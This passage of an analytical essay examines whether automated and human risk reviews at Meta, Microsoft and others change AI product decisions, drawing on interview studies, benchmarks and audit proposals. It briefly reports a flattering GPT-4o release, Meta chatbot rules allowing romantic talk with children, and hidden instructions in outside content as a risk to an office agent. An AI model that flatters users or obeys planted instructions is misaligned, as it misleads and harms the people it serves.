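Meta has a strong argument for automating reviews, starting with the volume of work. If the company carries out 30,000 reviews a year and each takes 12 hours, it needs about 200 full-time reviewers, many of whom would spend their days copying facts from one form to another. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that "humans can only do so much in a period of time", but also wanted people to keep checks on the software.

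Software can also apply a rule more consistently than 200 reviewers. Its mistakes are consistent too, so if it misapplies a rule, it could affect thousands of releases. But once the company finds the mistake, it can correct the software and rerun the reviews of every release since the mistake began. It would be much harder to find every case in which one of 200 people had misunderstood the rule.

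The biggest advantage of automating reviews may be earlier warnings. Meta's software scans for problems while engineers are still writing the code, when the design is easy to change. It can also check products against hundreds of changing privacy laws, which no individual could do.

Meta argues that automating routine work frees experts for new and serious problems. This depends on whether the company keeps those experts. Suppose 100 reviewers spend 70 per cent of their time on routine cases, and software takes over all of that work. If the company keeps all 100, the time available for hard cases more than triples. If it keeps 30, that time doesn't increase, and the benefit is a smaller wage bill. Meta cut jobs, but hasn't published how much time its remaining experts spend on hard cases.

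### What critics fear, and how far Meta's replies go

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that product teams would be judging themselves. Krieger told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, that Meta doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy, and that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger thought automation could streamline reviews but expected their quality to suffer if Meta pushed it too far.

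Meta says people still handle novel cases. But somebody has to recognise that a case is novel, and according to the leaked slide, much of that job falls to product teams. Each of the four releases that turned the messaging app into a live tracker would have looked routine, so the product team would have had no reason to ask for a reviewer.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji object more broadly that AI trained on Meta's past decisions will repeat its past mistakes. They cite an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Software that applied this policy consistently would have approved such a chatbot. But Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the policy, so the example counts at least as much against human review.

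They also claim, too strongly, that AI can't identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns. An AI model can combine two familiar facts, such as that an app shares its users' locations and that some users have abusive partners, and find a danger that nobody at the company has listed. Whether it does so reliably needs to be tested.

Their point that cutting risk staff removes people who might push back or become whistleblowers is harder to answer. At OpenAI, the only warning about the flattering version of GPT-4o came from testers who felt something was off, and a questionnaire that produces an instant decision has no obvious place to record that feeling. A Meta employee close to the reviews told NPR, "We provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong." A former employee thought faster reviews might be self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly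 finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.

Meta also says it audits the automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. This safeguard is much better than trusting the software, but its value depends on how Meta picks the cases and whether the auditors open the product. An audit after launch also comes too late for anyone the product has already harmed.

### How well AI finds risks

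No published study tests Meta's system, but researchers have measured how well other AI models do similar work. In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested five models on privacy impact assessments that US federal agencies had written and published. From 499 assessments, they kept the 73 in which they could cleanly separate the description of the system from the experts' analysis. Each model read the description and listed up to ten risks and ten mitigations. Another AI model then compared the lists with the experts' 451 risks and 831 mitigations.

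GPT-5.4 mini performed best overall, finding an average of 42 per cent of the experts' risks, and 44 per cent of the risks it listed matched one of theirs. About 19 per cent matched when the researchers compared the experts' analysis of one system with their analysis of another chosen at random, so the model did more than repeat stock phrases. The models did slightly better on mitigations, possibly because standard measures such as encryption suit many systems.

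Across all five models, the miss rate was about 31 per cent for security risks but 91 per cent for the risk that people couldn't see, correct or challenge the information an agency held about them. A model with this weakness might flag the risk of hacking to Holt's team but miss that a customer has no way to get a wrong payment reversed.

These results probably understate what the best AI systems can do, because all five models were small or mid-sized. Some of the models' unmatched risks may also have been real ones that the experts missed. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how closely a second team of experts would have matched the first. If two expert teams would have only half of their risks in common, 42 per cent is quite good.

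AI looks more useful when it helps people instead of working alone. Lee, Yang and colleagues (*Privy*, 2025) recruited 24 people who worked on AI products but weren't privacy experts. Half used a tool that offered AI suggestions, and half followed the same steps in a plain template. Each person described three privacy risks of an invented product and proposed mitigations. The product was either a meeting assistant or a feature for choosing who sees a social media post. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports from 1 to 6 without knowing whether each came from the tool or the template.

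| Experts' average rating | With AI suggestions | Plain template |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risks could do significant harm | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan addresses the risks | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

A rating of 3 meant "slightly disagree" and 4 meant "slightly agree", so the AI suggestions raised the plans from doubtful to acceptable. This is good evidence that AI can help a non-expert write a better first draft. It doesn't show how many risks the participants missed, because each was asked for only three.

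The experiment also gives some support to Krieger's worry about self-assessment. Although participants had no launch date to meet, across both versions they thought their mitigations were effective for 78 per cent of the risks. The experts' average rating for effectiveness was 3.86, just short of "slightly agree".

For triage, the direction of an AI model's errors matters as much as their number. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) found that models rated texts as "somewhat private" or "very private" more often than people did. A triage system like this would send reviewers too many harmless cases, which is usually better than clearing dangerous ones. The models' ratings were close to the average person's but further from those of individuals. That could be a problem for a product that shares people's locations, since someone hiding from a violent partner would see more risk in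 it than the average person does.

Models can also do well on one part of a judgement and badly on another. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older small model, with people at classifying reports of injuries involving self-driving cars. The model agreed with people about who was harmed at least as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.77 against 0.67), but it agreed with them less well than they did with each other about what had gone wrong (0.51 against 0.80). These reports described past incidents, whereas a reviewer has to imagine an incident that hasn't happened yet.

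### Whether experts really double-check

Meta's design relies on experts to catch the AI's mistakes, but people may stop looking closely when the AI has already written an answer. In the shopping-assistant experiment by Park and colleagues, software flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. The researchers counted only 51 of the 310 as successful attacks, so the software probably raised many false alarms, as some students testing the assistant complained. Yet the students chose the same category of failure as the software in 264 of the 275 flagged exchanges, and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. One student admitted that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

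A professional reviewer with forty AI-drafted files to approve by Friday might behave much like students in a 12-minute class exercise, even though the professional has more at stake. A company can test this by planting errors, such as a wrong deletion period, in some of the drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

A second AI model that replaces the human checker may be too lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam more generously than the human examiners did and largely overlooked the weaknesses they found. GPT-4o is an old model, but a company should still test any AI checker against experts before relying on it.

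### What Meta would have to publish

Protti's October 2025 memo claimed "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", and the March 2026 account says AI helps teams address problems "faster and more accurately", but neither gives a figure to support its claim.

A single accuracy figure wouldn't help much, because if 1 per cent of releases are high-risk, software that approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time. The figure also depends on what Meta counts as a correct answer. Software could be excellent at finding the applicable rules, and so improve "compliance outcomes", while missing every harm that no rule covers.

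To let outsiders check the claim, Meta would have to publish:

- the number of releases that went out without a human review, broken down by subject, including risks to young people and AI safety;
- the share of dangerous releases missed and harmless ones flagged, both by the old process and by the new one, on the same set of past cases;
- how it chooses decisions to audit, what the auditors examine and how often they disagree with the software;
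- how often product teams ask for a human review;
- the hours that experts spend on each high-risk case, before and after the staff cuts.

For the comparison on past cases, experts should decide which releases were dangerous without seeing what either process concluded. The test also needs many dangerous releases. If people miss 10 per cent of them and the software misses 5 per cent, Meta would need roughly 430 per process for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many, but one with tens of thousands of reviews a year could collect them fairly quickly.

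Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want companies to publish the risk assessments themselves. Meta could reasonably object that publishing them would reveal unreleased products and help attackers, but publishing the totals above would do neither. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, makes a similar request about content moderation. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, it calls for transparency about Meta's assessments of its newer AI models and for independent oversight.

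An outsider could also check the case files in confidence. Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC requires independent audits of its privacy controls every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance. Meta is now disputing the FTC's jurisdiction over that settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The auditors could draw their own sample of a few hundred automated approvals, open the products and publish how many should have gone to a person. Because the settlement is about privacy, someone else would have to check the decisions on young people's safety and AI.

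## Whether reviews change product decisions

Even if an outside auditor could establish that a company's reviews rarely clear a dangerous product, the auditor might not know whether the reviews made any product safer, because the product teams might have built the same safeguards anyway. To find out, the company has to compare what it released with what it would have released without the reviews. This difference, called the reviews' counterfactual influence, is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the company would have released.

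For the invented assistant that pays people's bills, a review could have any of these effects:

- Cancellation: the company drops the assistant.
- Delay: the assistant launches in January instead of November.
- Redesign: customers have to type in the amount of an unusual bill.
- Launch condition: the team can't add handwritten bills until it has tested them.
- Wording: the terms of service now mention that the assistant can misread a bill.
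- Anticipation: Karen Holt's team expects reviewers to object to automatic rent payments, so it never proposes them.

Some of these effects matter much more than others. A sentence in the terms of service may protect only the company, and a delay helps customers only if the team uses the time to fix something. Anticipation of the review could easily be the largest effect, but it does not appear in the review's records.

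### Review counts and rejection rates

Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year, and Meta counts tens of thousands of reviews. These totals measure how much reviewing the companies do. A company could double its total by splitting each review in two, without making any product safer.

Rejection rates are ambiguous evidence of whether reviews change products. If a company rejects 2 of the 400 products it reviews, its reviewers may be approving whatever they see, or they may be getting teams to fix serious problems before the final decision. Stanford's ethics panel eventually supported all 41 proposals in its first year, some of them after the researchers had changed their projects. A high rejection rate isn't necessarily a good sign, since it may mean that teams don't understand the rules until they have built something that breaks them.

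Some of the most effective rules may never produce a rejection. Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' AI applications ban "restricted" uses and send sensitive ones to review. If a team reads the rules and drops a banned idea, the reviewers never see it.

### Separating the review from the team's own plans

Suppose a company completes 400 reviews in a year, and its records show that the product changed during 120 of them. The company can truthfully say that 30 per cent of reviews led to a safer product only if the teams weren't already planning those changes. The company can check this because each team filed a dated plan before its review, listing the safeguards it intended to build.

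| | Cases | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews completed | 400 | 100% |
| Product changed during the review | 120 | 30% |
| Change was already in the team's plan | 70 | 17.5% |
| Change was not in the plan | 50 | 12.5% |

Taking the plans into account reduces the apparent influence of the reviews from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent. This is a much better estimate, but it could still be too high or too low.

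The share of products changed after a review could overstate the effect of reviews, because teams also find faults on their own in the last weeks before a launch. For example, a company might review 400 products and then make safety changes to 50 of them, or 12.5 per cent. If 400 similar products launched without a review and their teams made unplanned safety changes to 20 of them, about 20 of the 50 changes would probably have happened anyway. That leaves 30 changes, or 7.5 per cent of the reviewed products, that the reviews may have caused.

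The estimate could be too low because teams anticipate reviews. Suppose 40 of the 70 planned changes were in the plans only because the teams knew a reviewer would ask for them. Those 40 are also effects of the review process, and adding them to the original 50 gives 90, or 22.5 per cent. The comparison also misses any product a team abandoned before filing a plan, and any lesson a team learned in one review and applied to its next product.

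To look cooperative, a team could also leave an obvious safeguard out of its plan and then agree to add it when the reviewer asks.

Finally, the count treats all changes alike. Fifty reworded notices would give the same 12.5 per cent as fifty repairs that stop customers losing money. Some changes may also do harm. One specialist interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), a study of ethics staff at technology companies, mentioned products that block or alter any output containing certain identity terms. This lowers the company's risk of embarrassment, but it can also erase the people those terms describe. Someone has to judge whether each change made the product better.

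### What companies publish

Microsoft's fairly detailed account of its release reviews omits how many products reviewers changed, delayed or blocked. Of its case studies, the one on Copilot Cowork, the office agent, comes closest to describing an effect. The Sensitive Uses team worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content. The product team then added to Microsoft 365's existing safeguards. Cowork now needs the user's approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It also refuses to evaluate the performance of individual employees.

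The order of events suggests that the review led to a redesign, but we don't know what the team was planning before the review. The team also had its own reasons to add an approval step, since few businesses would buy an agent that emailed their clients without asking.

Microsoft could publish the outcomes of its reviews without revealing unreleased products, because it already does so for reports of security and safety problems. In 2025, more than 600 of the reports sent to its security response centre became full AI safety or security cases. The company gives the share of cases in each category, such as the 21.3 per cent that involved information disclosure and the 4.5 per cent that staff couldn't reproduce. A similar table for reviews could list how many products shipped as proposed, shipped with changes, shipped late or never shipped. This would be a start, though it wouldn't measure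 whether the reviews caused those outcomes.

Court records and leaks have an advantage over these reports because the company doesn't choose what they contain. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified to two formal requests to delay models. According to press reports, a Meta memo in early 2025 reduced the privacy teams' authority to delay launches. Companies don't usually take away a power that nobody uses, so Meta's reviewers had probably been delaying some products. We can't tell whether the delays made those products safer.

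### What staff tell researchers

Interviews with staff are a better source on what happens between a reviewer's objection and the launch. Deng and colleagues collected 161 studies of responsible AI work in industry, all published by August 2025. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of this kind.

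The studies describe growth in formal processes. In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested an AI system for fairness, and those who had were usually responding to a public incident or to pressure from a committed individual. Since 2023, more of the studies describe established procedures, specialist jobs and oversight boards. Some leading companies now check that their AI tools meet risk thresholds before deployment. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

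More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Staff describe understaffed teams and evaluations they have to fit into other people's schedules. Leaders tend to resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch, which is when a review would have to change a product decision.

Both findings can be true, since a company can set up a review board and then give it too few staff. But the figure of 120 counts papers, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect this work. Researchers also mostly interview people who care about responsible AI, who remember the arguments they lost and may forget the many small requests that a product team accepted without argument. Most of the studies are also about older kinds of AI than the generative systems that companies now release.

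The larger problem is the choice of methods. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and only two reported controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues don't describe either experiment as a test of an internal review. An interviewee can believe that a review improved a product without knowing what the product team would have done otherwise.

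### Why some objections never reach the record

An older interview study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), helps explain why a company's records may contain fewer objections than its staff have. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded.

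The interviewees' worries were mostly about their careers. One, whom the researchers call Sam, said that arguing loudly for slowing a product down was "a risky thing to do". Another, Dave, had started the AI ethics work at a previous company and left because he expected to be the one telling a team to cancel a launch. He would have had no protection, and he pointed out that people in this position often aren't senior enough to make such decisions. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also often the most committed to the work.

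If people like Sam keep quiet, the review's records will show fewer disagreements than there were, and the company may conclude from this that its products are fine. A review also can't influence a team that has never heard of it. When Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether their employer had a responsible AI team, six replied and only one knew of such a team.

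Only a small minority of the study's participants described a formal process, in which an impact assessment early in development could send a sensitive product to a committee. Those who had one usually liked it, and one person said it caught things that would otherwise have been missed. Such processes have become more common since the study, so fewer reviewers should have to rely on charm and personal contacts.

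A formal review process doesn't guarantee that reviewers will influence the product. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. One worked at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures. Three months before a major product shipped, this person was asked to help reduce its problems and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

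Participants had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over getting them fixed, which makes sense because measuring a problem doesn't force a product team to give anything up. One ethics team wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team thought the feature was too exciting to lose, so it kept the feature but accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the product. The company could accurately record this as a review that changed the product, even though the reviewers lost the argument they cared about most.

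Participants at different companies also said that staff had already found some of the faults that made the news after generative AI launches. Better testing before the launch wouldn't have helped much in those cases, because the company knew about the problem and chose to work on something else.

Many participants said they knew little about how product teams made their final decisions, so even the people closest to these reviews often can't tell a researcher how much the reviews influenced those decisions.

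Commercial pressure probably isn't the only reason concerns get lost. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. The participants worked for police forces, charities and research groups as well as companies, and broadly shared the same goal. Some ethical concerns shaped the systems, but others were narrowed, put off or dropped.

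An ethical problem can look like a technical one. Some systems search escort advertisements for signs of trafficking, but the same signs appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A developer might treat this as a data accuracy problem and never mention it to an ethics reviewer. The review records would then contain no objection, even though the system could expose people to police attention for no good reason.

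### What happened to 446 papers after an ethics objection

Researchers can compare the work before and after a review instead of asking people whether the review influenced them. The research above includes no large-scale comparison of this kind published by a company, but academic publishing provides a useful parallel.

At ICLR, a large AI conference, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They matched 446 of those with a later public version and compared the two versions to see whether the authors had changed what the reviewer objected to.

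| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly a change in wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| A change in methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17.0% |

In the last group, authors made changes such as removing information that identified people, adding safety evaluations or restricting access to their data. In the other 83 per cent, they left the research itself unchanged.

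The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 cases. Authors often made partial concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. Something similar could easily happen in a company when a team promises to meet a launch condition after release. Holt has good reason to agree in November to test handwritten bills, but much less reason to run the test in February, when the reviewer has moved on to another product.

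The 17 per cent isn't an estimate of how often company reviews work, because these reviewers had lost their leverage once the paper was rejected, while a company's reviewers may still be able to hold up a launch. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the 76 changes might have happened without a flag. But it could also have missed projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Nishi and colleagues had no confirmed later version for 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. If flags led authors to abandon one in ten of those, 141 projects were cancelled, nearly twice the number that were changed.

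Still, the method is worth borrowing. It separates changes in wording from changes in substance, which a company's own records may not do.

### Symbolic compliance

Some legal scholars expect reviews that exist to satisfy regulators to have little influence on product decisions. Such reviews can be a form of symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the procedures a regulator wants to see without changing the practices the law was meant to change.

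The argument began with employment law. As Ahlawat and colleagues explain, Lauren Edelman studied how American companies responded to anti-discrimination laws that didn't define exactly what employers had to do. Companies filled the gap with their own formal structures and policies. These could make a company look fair whether or not it was, and they shaped what people came to think the law required.

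Waldman (2020) applied the idea to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise*. Privacy laws often use vague terms and require companies to follow a process. European law, for example, lets a company process personal data if it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so, which leaves the company's own lawyers a lot of room to decide what counts. When a dispute reaches court, judges may at first only mention that the company has a compliance programme. Later they may treat the programme as relevant evidence and eventually defer to it, which lets the company comply with the law by having the right paperwork.

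Waldman includes impact assessments in this criticism, along with privacy policies, staff training, audits and paper trails. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) quotes Waldman as writing that "mere symbols of compliance are standing in for real privacy protections." In a later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman describes such procedures as performances that regulators and companies have repeated until the procedures seem to be privacy law itself.

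The evidence comes largely from people inside the industry. For the 2020 article, Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at companies that sell compliance products, and watched product demonstrations. A later book draws on dozens more interviews. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the book describes how companies limit the influence of well-meaning privacy staff and turn their work towards collecting more data.

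Facebook's history partly fits Waldman's argument. The company already had a privacy review when the FTC penalised it in 2019, so having a review didn't keep it out of trouble. But the FTC didn't accept the existence of the review as enough, which it would have done if the strongest version of the argument were right.

The startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied held a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the organisation's processes, while the EU's AI Act sets requirements for each AI system, such as what it must log. A company acting in good faith can therefore hold a genuine certificate while its developers don't know what the Act requires of their product.

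It is less clear that more regulation makes the problem worse. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that growing regulatory pressure leads companies to add visible structures, such as advisory committees without a veto, faster than they increase their control over AI. This hypothesis is testable but so far unconfirmed.

The main argument that reviews can change product decisions is that a required procedure gives reviewers bargaining power, because they can point to a mandatory form instead of asking for a favour. Ahlawat and colleagues found that established release processes gave ethics staff more power in negotiations, though product teams usually made the final decision. At some companies the process began as optional, with ethics staff chasing teams to take part, and became compulsory once senior leaders supported it. Some senior leaders also read the documents closely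 and questioned data that looked cherry-picked.

Citing the law was the most effective way to change a product decision. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". A determined employee can therefore change a product by using a procedure that was originally created to satisfy a regulator.

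But this kind of leverage works best for harms that the law covers. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when the work has a serious downside for the product and there is no near-term legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Regulation gave another participant's team more power but narrowed what it could use that power for. The team had been working on transparency and on explaining AI decisions to users until the company moved it to legal compliance.

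Waldman and Edelman give good reason not to treat the existence of a review as evidence that it works. But they don't show that reviews have no effect, and the interviews with ethics staff suggest that some reviews have one. If reviews are mostly symbolic, they should mostly change documents and wording, whereas if they give staff real leverage, they should also change products, especially where a lawyer can point to a rule.

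### A study that would settle more

A company could test whether reviews change product decisions by introducing them in some divisions before others and having outsiders compare the products. Suppose it has 12 divisions that each release about 25 products a quarter. In the first quarter, none of them uses the new reviews. Three divisions, chosen at random, start in the second quarter, and three more start each quarter until all 12 are using the reviews in the fifth.

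Over the five quarters, this gives 750 releases with the new reviews and 750 without. The staggered start lets the researchers account for other changes during that time. If a scandal in the third quarter makes every team more careful, the researchers can measure that effect in the divisions that haven't started yet and subtract it. The random order keeps the company from starting with its most eager divisions.

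Every team in every division files a dated plan before any review. The plan lists the features, the safeguards and the intended launch date, and someone outside the company keeps a copy so nobody can edit it later. After the launch, outside assessors open the product and compare it with the plan. As far as possible, they shouldn't know whether the product went through the new review. They record unplanned changes and judge whether each one affects only the wording or makes the product safer. They also record plans that never led to a release, because those products may have been cancelled.

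This allows two useful comparisons:

- The gap between plans and products, with and without reviews, measures what changes during the review itself. If teams make unplanned safety changes to 5 per cent of products without reviews and 12.5 per cent with them, the reviews account for the extra 7.5 percentage points.
- The plans themselves can reveal anticipation. If teams start proposing safer products once they know that a reviewer will see them, the plans should improve when a division joins.

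A study of this size would have a little over an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 5 and 12.5 per cent, if products from the same division are only mildly similar. It would be much too small to show that reviews prevent rare disasters. For that, researchers would have to combine data from several companies or rely on the assessors' judgement of which faults were dangerous.

As *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends, the researchers should also record whether the company accepted, overrode or ignored each objection, and they should cover the many decisions that come before a release. For an AI model, those include which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. By the time a finished model reaches its release review, these decisions may have made the launch almost inevitable. Researchers who looked only at the last meeting could miss the influence reviewers had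 six months earlier, or overestimate the influence of reviewers who win only small arguments at the end.

A company can't withhold reviews from dangerous products for an experiment, and in many cases the law wouldn't allow it. It could instead keep all its existing reviews and stagger only an addition, such as a fairness review or a right to escalate. It could also stagger a switch to automated reviews, which would have been a good way for Meta to test its claims about accuracy. Any product that could cause severe harm should get the stricter process from the start, and the researchers would leave it out of the comparison.

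Teams might also behave differently because they know outsiders will inspect their products. If this makes the divisions without reviews more careful, the study will underestimate the effect of reviews. Shortening the plan to a page and inspecting only a random sample of products would reduce the problem and cost less.

The company should agree in advance to publish the results, including unflattering ones. The assessors should also check some of the products six months after launch to see whether the safeguards the reviewers obtained are still in place.
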